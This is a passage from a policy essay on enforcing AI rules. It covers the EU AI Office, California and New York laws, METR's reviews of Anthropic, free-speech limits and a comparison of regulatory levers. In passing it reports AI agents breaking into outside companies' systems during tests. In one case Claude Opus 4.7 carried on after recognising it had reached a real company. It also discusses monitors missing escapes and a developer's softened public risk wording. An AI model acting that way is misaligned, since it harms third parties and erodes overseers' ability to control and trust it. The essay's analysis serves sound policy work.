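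In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence at first sight shows a breach. Ordinarily, the company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission can fine a company for conduct up to five years old, and each new step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Four months of questions

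The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, didn't name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

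In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months of enforcement, there is no known fine or order against a model.

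That isn't slow for the Commission, whose competition cases often take years. But the break-ins make an awkward first case, because lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers accidents during research. The best-known break-ins also happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained its power to fine, so the companies may argue that it can't fine them for those.

The Commission also depended on companies to tell it what had happened. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but either way the information came from the company responsible for the accident.

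Few people are available to check such information. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports slightly different figures from a Commission official, who said the whole AI Office has 145 people, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

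National authorities may be further behind. They are responsible for most small undressing apps, because the AI Office supervises only systems that come from the model's own provider or are built into very large platforms and search engines. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

### California, New York and Britain

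SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Only California's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and there appears to have been no public case under it so far. New York's RAISE Act hasn't taken effect yet. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models through voluntary agreements and can't compel a company to take part.

An early dispute in California shows how hard enforcement may be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said the wording was ambiguous.

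Outsiders could make this accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and its assessment of the model. But to settle the matter, a court would have to interpret an ambiguous promise that the company had written itself.

### What studies of compliance have found

New York City's law on hiring algorithms is an older and less encouraging example. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use such tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

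The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published no audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The difference suggests that the agency lacked the expertise or time to recognise breaches.

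Even a completed audit may not lead an employer to change its hiring tool. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the auditor divides the first figure by the second and publishes a ratio of 0.6. The city's audit law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to bring a case under them.

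Studies of AI developers mostly measure what companies publish. Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and the effects of their models in use. Some of the fall may be due to harder indicators, since the indicators had changed since 2024. The EU's duty to publish a summary of training data had begun only months before and didn't yet apply to older models.

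Safety frameworks also score poorly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 companies would have scored 52%, so companies could do much better by copying one another. SaferAI campaigns for stricter enforcement and chose demanding criteria, so the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages.

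Neither study could show whether companies followed their published frameworks. A developer could score well by writing an excellent framework and then ignore it. Someone would have to examine the company's internal practices to find out.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

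Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access later in the year, which is some evidence that a critical reviewer won't automatically lose access. But the terms of access varied widely. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it worked mainly from what Anthropic told it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The deepest review was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

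| Subject of the review | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 working days of access to the model | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Risks from misaligned models (October) | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though it made no redactions |
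| Speed of AI research (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could say so |

METR took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

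The access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and the company called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

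The public wording was more reassuring than the private evidence, though it wasn't false, and nobody could have noticed the difference from the published version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

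METR's work also shows the limits of measurement. Its main benchmark analysis estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If a law required extra precautions once research had doubled in speed, a company could choose an analysis that put its speed-up below that threshold, and a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong.

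Readers can't check METR's judgment either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger under review. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

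METR relied on Anthropic's records, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It could therefore find contradictions in the evidence, but it would have had trouble detecting anything the company had left out.

### Secrets, expertise and box-ticking

Commercial secrecy is a better reason for keeping evidence from the public than for keeping it from a regulator. The European Commission can demand confidential documents and must protect the business secrets in them, so it could ask Anthropic for the evidence that METR had to leave out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would get the evidence only once, whereas the Commission can use its standing power to track changes from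 one model to the next.

Regulators also need staff who can understand the information they get. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks, to study one question at one cooperative company. The Commission names five main kinds of systemic risk, from weapons to manipulation. Studying all five this closely at ten companies would take about 1,375 person-weeks, or about 31 people working for a year. That would occupy most of the 36-person unit, and many of the models would be out of date before the work was finished. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

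Hiring outside experts helps, but the best-qualified ones often already work with the companies. When the Commission appoints an evaluator, it has to consider any contracts the evaluator has had with AI providers in at least the past 12 months. METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic might count as such a contract. Excluding every group with these ties would leave the Commission with people who have never seen inside a leading laboratory, so it should instead disclose the ties and avoid assigning evaluators to companies they have recently worked with.

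An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. Such enforcement could provoke political opposition. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

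Regulators can discourage box-ticking without verifying everything. A regulator could choose a few tests from each company's report, without telling the company in advance which ones, then ask for the original logs and repeat the tests on the same version of the model. The developer with the two-person biology test might go unnoticed once, but it would have to expect that an evaluator could ask for the other 18 names.

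## How do these rules compare with content moderation?

The rules on AI differ from content moderation in other ways besides ease of checking. The table compares six "levers", or points where the law can act. "Who pays" means who bears the cost first, since companies usually pass it on to their customers.

| Lever | Harms it reaches | Precision | When it acts | Ease of checking | Ease of evasion | Who pays | Evidence that it works |
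|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output moderation | Harmful text, pictures and actions on services a company controls | High, but with many false alarms when harm is rare | During use or after publication | Easy: outsiders can try it | Easy with open weights or a weaker service | AI companies and platforms; victims if removal comes late | Good for some filters, weaker for removal |
| Development duties | Rare dangerous knowledge, some bad conduct | Low: every user gets the same model | Before release | Hard without internal records | Hard for missing rare knowledge, easy for trained refusals | Developers | Fair from experiments, little from laws |
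| Chip and cloud rules | Anything that needs a lot of computing | Very low | Before or during training | Fairly easy for big clusters, hard for smuggled chips | Moderate: smuggling, front companies | Chip sellers, cloud companies, harmless customers | Good for effects on trade, weak for safety |
| Lifecycle duties | Faults and accidents that companies look for | Medium | From testing to withdrawal | Hard without access to the company | Easy: test less, report less | Developers | Encouraging in aviation, mixed in medicine, thin for AI |
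| Tool bans | Products with a recognisable harmful use | High for single-purpose apps, lower for general tools | Before or during sale | Fairly easy: try the tool | Moderate: anonymous or foreign sellers | Toolmakers | Very new |
| Distribution duties | Tools that need a host, shop, advert or payment | Medium | At listing or after a report | Easy for open listings, hard for renamed models | Moderate: other sites, cryptocurrency | Hosts, stores, payment firms | Good for removals, unknown for total use |

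The checking column probably deserves more weight than the size of any fine. LawAI points out that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. A 1% chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $10,000, while a 50% chance of a $50,000 fine has an expected cost of $25,000. Output moderation and tool bans are relatively easy to check because anyone with an account can test the product.

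### A fake nude and a break-in

Suppose a man wants a fake nude of a colleague. Output moderation stops him if he asks a well-protected chatbot, but not if he uses an undressing app, whose owner wants to sell such pictures. A platform can remove the picture if he posts it. A development duty to clean the training data would make the original model worse at generating nudity, but he could download an add-on that restores the ability. Chip rules would not stop him because he can run the model on a home computer. A lifecycle duty to test before release would show whether a chatbot complies with such requests, though an incident report would come after the colleague had suffered.

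A tool ban makes the undressing app illegal and forces the chatbot's owner to install a filter. Distribution duties then make the app harder to find and pay for, which mostly stops casual users.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's systems while trying to pass a test, as OpenAI's did in July. Output moderation has to judge the agent's actions, and can help if the company running the agent leaves it on. A development duty could require training the agent to stay within its instructions, but developers can't yet rely on such training. Cloud rules show how much computing the agent uses but not what it is doing, although a cloud company that learned of an attack could cut the agent off immediately.

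Lifecycle duties fit this harm best because they can cover how the company runs and monitors its tests. A ban on hacking tools would hardly help because the agents weren't a hacking product. Distribution duties also do little about a prototype that never leaves the laboratory.

Ranked from most useful (1) to least useful (6), the levers come out in a different order for each harm:

| Lever | Fake nude | Agent's break-in |
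|---|---|---|
| Output moderation | 3 | 2 |
| Development duties | 4 | 3 |
| Chip and cloud rules | 6 | 4 |
| Lifecycle duties | 5 | 1 |
| Tool bans | 1 | 6 |
| Distribution duties | 2 | 5 |

These rankings are judgements, and the details of a case can change them. Once somebody has published the nude, removal is the most urgent measure. If a criminal carries out the break-in with an open-weight model, nobody is monitoring the agent, so more depends on what the developer did before release and how well the victim protects its systems. The rankings differ mainly because a fake nude takes a cheap model and a product that people can recognise, while the July break-in took a very capable general agent, which few companies can build.

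### Should the law govern uses?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for regulating uses in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on information the model doesn't have. For example, a phishing email might contain only a deadline and a request to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model doesn't have when it writes the email, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

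Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model that only told the truth could still be used for disinformation. It could accurately summarise news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information did 50 times as much as false information to increase vaccine hesitancy. They conclude that most defences, such as the scanners that check incoming email, belong where attackers use the output.

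They allow some exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew this example after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about who has consented. They still think that refusing to make any nudes is often a worthwhile tradeoff, because it inconveniences ordinary users much less than refusing to write emails would.

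That concession means a legal rule can sensibly apply to a model or product even when the harm depends on context, provided that the lawful uses the rule blocks are few or unimportant. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued more broadly in a 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it.

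Agents weaken the argument about missing context in another way. An agent that spends hours inside a computer network has far more context than a model that writes one email. In one of Anthropic's accidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's system and carried on. Because it already had the relevant fact, better training or monitoring might have helped. The argument still holds when a criminal splits a project into harmless-looking pieces.

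### Or the companies that build it?

In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht takes the opposite side and wants laws to regulate the "inputs" to AI, such as computing power and the companies that develop models. Leicht argues that product rules can't weigh a general system's benefits against its harms. The abilities that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal, but a company can't defend itself against a victim's lawsuit by citing the children its model has taught.

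This is true of only some product law. Medicines regulators approve drugs with serious side effects when the benefits are greater, and American courts often weigh a design's usefulness against its risks before calling it defective. The objection is more persuasive when many agencies each regulate one kind of harm, because none of them is responsible for the benefits lost elsewhere.

Leicht's second argument is that autonomous agents make it hard to say who is responsible. An agent may have vague instructions or act for several people at once, and a developer that can't predict what it will do may not release it if faced with strict liability. Legislators can still assign responsibility. According to LawAI, California's AB 316 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law doesn't settle how much care a developer owes, though.

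Leicht also points to effects that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have harmed teenagers' mental health, the harm came from their combined spread, so a review of the first iPhone would have missed it. Input rules make it no easier to predict how a technology will change society, since a review of the iPhone's chips would have missed the harm too.

The case is strongest for models that companies use only internally. Product rules generally start when a company sells something, but the July break-ins showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. Those attacks were fast and hidden, and OpenAI noticed the one on Hugging Face only days later. A law that applied only after a customer misused the model would not have covered them.

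Leicht accepts that leaving outputs mostly alone will allow some scams, crimes and other harms that the law could have prevented. That may be reasonable when the alternative is to require proof that every general-purpose model is safe for every use. It makes little sense for undressing apps, because the public would lose almost nothing useful if they were banned. The argument is therefore much stronger for addressing the break-in through rules on developers than for leaving the fake nude to input rules.

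### Resilience

A third approach is resilience, which means making society harder to damage. Narayanan and Kapoor took up this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and argued against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and say it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, a policy that depends on denying people access will eventually fail.

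Resilience works well against many break-ins. Repairing a software flaw protects a company from every attacker who relies on that flaw, whether a criminal, a foreign state or a badly supervised agent. The public Python site that removed Claude's malicious package didn't need to know how Anthropic had trained the model. But other systems had already run the package by then, and some victims never notice an intrusion. This approach also leaves small organisations to pay much of the cost, and they may not be able to afford good defences.

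It is harder to make a person resilient to a fake nude. Schools can respond better, platforms can remove pictures faster, and friends can refuse to share them, but none of this prevents the humiliation. LawAI prefers defensive measures where they are possible, but recognises that limiting access is the only realistic protection against some dangers, such as nuclear weapons. Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defences, so their argument doesn't rule out bans or duties on developers.

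### Speech, conduct and code in American law

The First Amendment limits how American legislators can regulate AI in any of these ways. Courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content, because a government could use them to suppress ideas it dislikes. Such a law normally has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the government must have a compelling reason and restrict no more speech than it needs to. A law on conduct that affects speech only incidentally usually faces an easier test, called "intermediate scrutiny", and many ordinary safety rules don't raise a free-speech question.

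Speech doesn't automatically get weaker First Amendment protection because it uses a new technology. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) sees that ruling as a barrier to legislators who want to weaken protection for newer media. According to LawAI, federal courts have also blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii that might have discouraged parody and satire.

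Whether AI output counts as speech is unsettled. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it does, and that the alternative is worse because the government could then decide what answers AI may give. The judge in the Character.AI case said in 2025 that she wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The case then settled, so no higher court considered the question. Even if output is speech, that is no defence when an agent steals data, because theft is illegal whether or not it involves speech.

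Courts have more experience with source code than with model weights. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several federal appeals courts treated code as speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could reason similarly about model weights, since they also perform a function. Weights are arguably less expressive than code because no human can read them, though a developer could reply that researchers share their work by publishing weights.

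A rule that does not target AI outputs may still depend on their content. Minnesota's law on undressing tools, in force from 1 August 2026, prohibits companies from letting people use a tool to make certain realistic nude images, so its scope depends on what the images show. The Minnesota Attorney General describes it as a ban on technology in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion*, while xAI, which makes Grok, calls it a content-based ban on speech. According to MPR News (2026), xAI also argues that the law is "clumsy" and that the company already polices its users. It is therefore offering moderation as the alternative to a tool ban.

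Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt condemns undressing apps but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict-liability law, so a company can be liable without having intended or known about the breach. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each breach. If four of the 400 nudes a day that got past the chatbot's filter in the earlier example were made in Minnesota, the company could face fines of $2 million a day. The EU's ban, by contrast, lets a company defend itself by showing that its safeguards are adequate.

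Minnesota's AI nudification law had an effect before any court had decided whether it was valid. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI changed Grok in the state after the ban began. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm, but left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

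Rules on a product's design face this problem too. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Davila, a federal judge in California, refused to block the state's rules on personalised social media feeds, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling for protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. If appeal courts uphold the distinction, legislators will find it easier to regulate how a system selects material than what the material says.

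### Making companies speak

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things, which affects every law that requires a company to publish something. xAI challenged AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, on this ground and lost the first ruling in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

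The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI argued that California was indirectly trying to influence its models' views. The judge found nothing in the law to support this, and observed that a customer might want to know whether a model had learned from medical data. But the decision was preliminary, and the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use to customers or that the law required too much.

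The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports this kind of law and argues in its brief that transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

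A ruling on climate reports suggests where the limit may lie. In November, the same appeals court held that California can make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but it temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A training-data summary resembles the emissions report, since both mostly state facts about the company. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires seem closer to the risk report because both require a company to judge uncertain dangers. They could be more vulnerable to legal challenge, although the state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also stronger.

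A confidential report to a regulator may be easier to defend than a public one, but customers and researchers learn nothing from it. Chip controls raise the fewest speech problems, because a law that restricts the sale of a machine does not limit what its owner may express.

### How Europe weighs expression

European law protects expression too, but it doesn't sort laws into the same tiers. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test. Political speech gets strong protection, while governments have more freedom to regulate commercial speech such as advertising.

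The other important difference is that privacy is also a right under the Convention, and governments may have to protect people from one another. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone placed a sexual advert on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented the police from identifying them. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy. A European court reviewing the ban on undressing tools would therefore weigh the maker's expression against the rights of the person in the picture.

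EU law still limits filtering. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a copyright rule that in practice makes large platforms filter uploads, but said a filter would violate freedom of expression if it couldn't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material. That could matter for chatbots that block every nude image because they can't check consent. A company may do this under its own rules, but a regulator that demanded it would have to show that a less restrictive safeguard wouldn't work.

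### Competition and open models

Most compliance costs don't rise in proportion to a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Size thresholds such as California's reduce this problem for small developers but leave their models less closely supervised.

More competition can make safety harder, because an attacker needs only one badly protected model. Suppose each supplier of a powerful model has a 90% chance of protecting it adequately. With three suppliers, there is a 27% chance that at least one model is badly protected, and with ten the chance is 65%. LawAI also warns that competitors may cut spending on safety when customers don't reward it.

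A concentrated market is easier to supervise, but its few large companies can put more pressure on their supervisors, and one company's mistake affects more users. Rivals can help expose problems, as Anthropic did when it searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Kuenzler and Schmid add that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act deals with how market incentives shape language models' output, and they want competition policy to fill the gap. Such a policy would give people a choice between models with different biases, but it wouldn't make any of them more secure.

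Open-weight models give small firms and researchers an alternative to the big suppliers. Rules that assume developers still control a model after releasing it threaten open-weight models most. A law that required all developers to monitor every user or recall every copy would effectively ban open weights, even if it never mentioned them.

Whether that would be justified depends on how much harm an open model adds to what people can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2024 that the added risk was low for automatically finding software flaws but substantial for intimate images made without consent. The finding on images has held up well, but the one on software flaws needs to be tested again, because models have become much better at hacking and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

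### When one rule helps another

Some measures can partly replace others. For a closed model, but not an open one, a strong output filter provides much of the protection that leaving dangerous text out of the training data would. A company that can withdraw a closed model within minutes can also tolerate slightly more uncertainty at release than one that is about to publish weights permanently.

Other rules work better together. The ban on undressing tools gives app stores and hosts a clear reason to remove them, and stores can keep an app from customers even when no regulator can find its anonymous developer. Cloud companies already measure computing use for billing, so regulators could use their records to check whether a developer had declared the true size of a training run. A mismatch would show regulators whom to investigate, though neither the billing records nor the declaration would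 reveal a dangerous model alone.

Adding layers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a test environment leaks once in 100 tests and a separate monitor misses one escape in ten. If the failures are independent, one test in 1,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. If the same mistake disables both, the figure could be as high as one in 100, in which case the monitor adds nothing. OpenAI's usual filters were off during the July test, so they couldn't back up the leaking environment. A separate team with the power to stop the test would have been a more independent safeguard, if it acted on the alarms.
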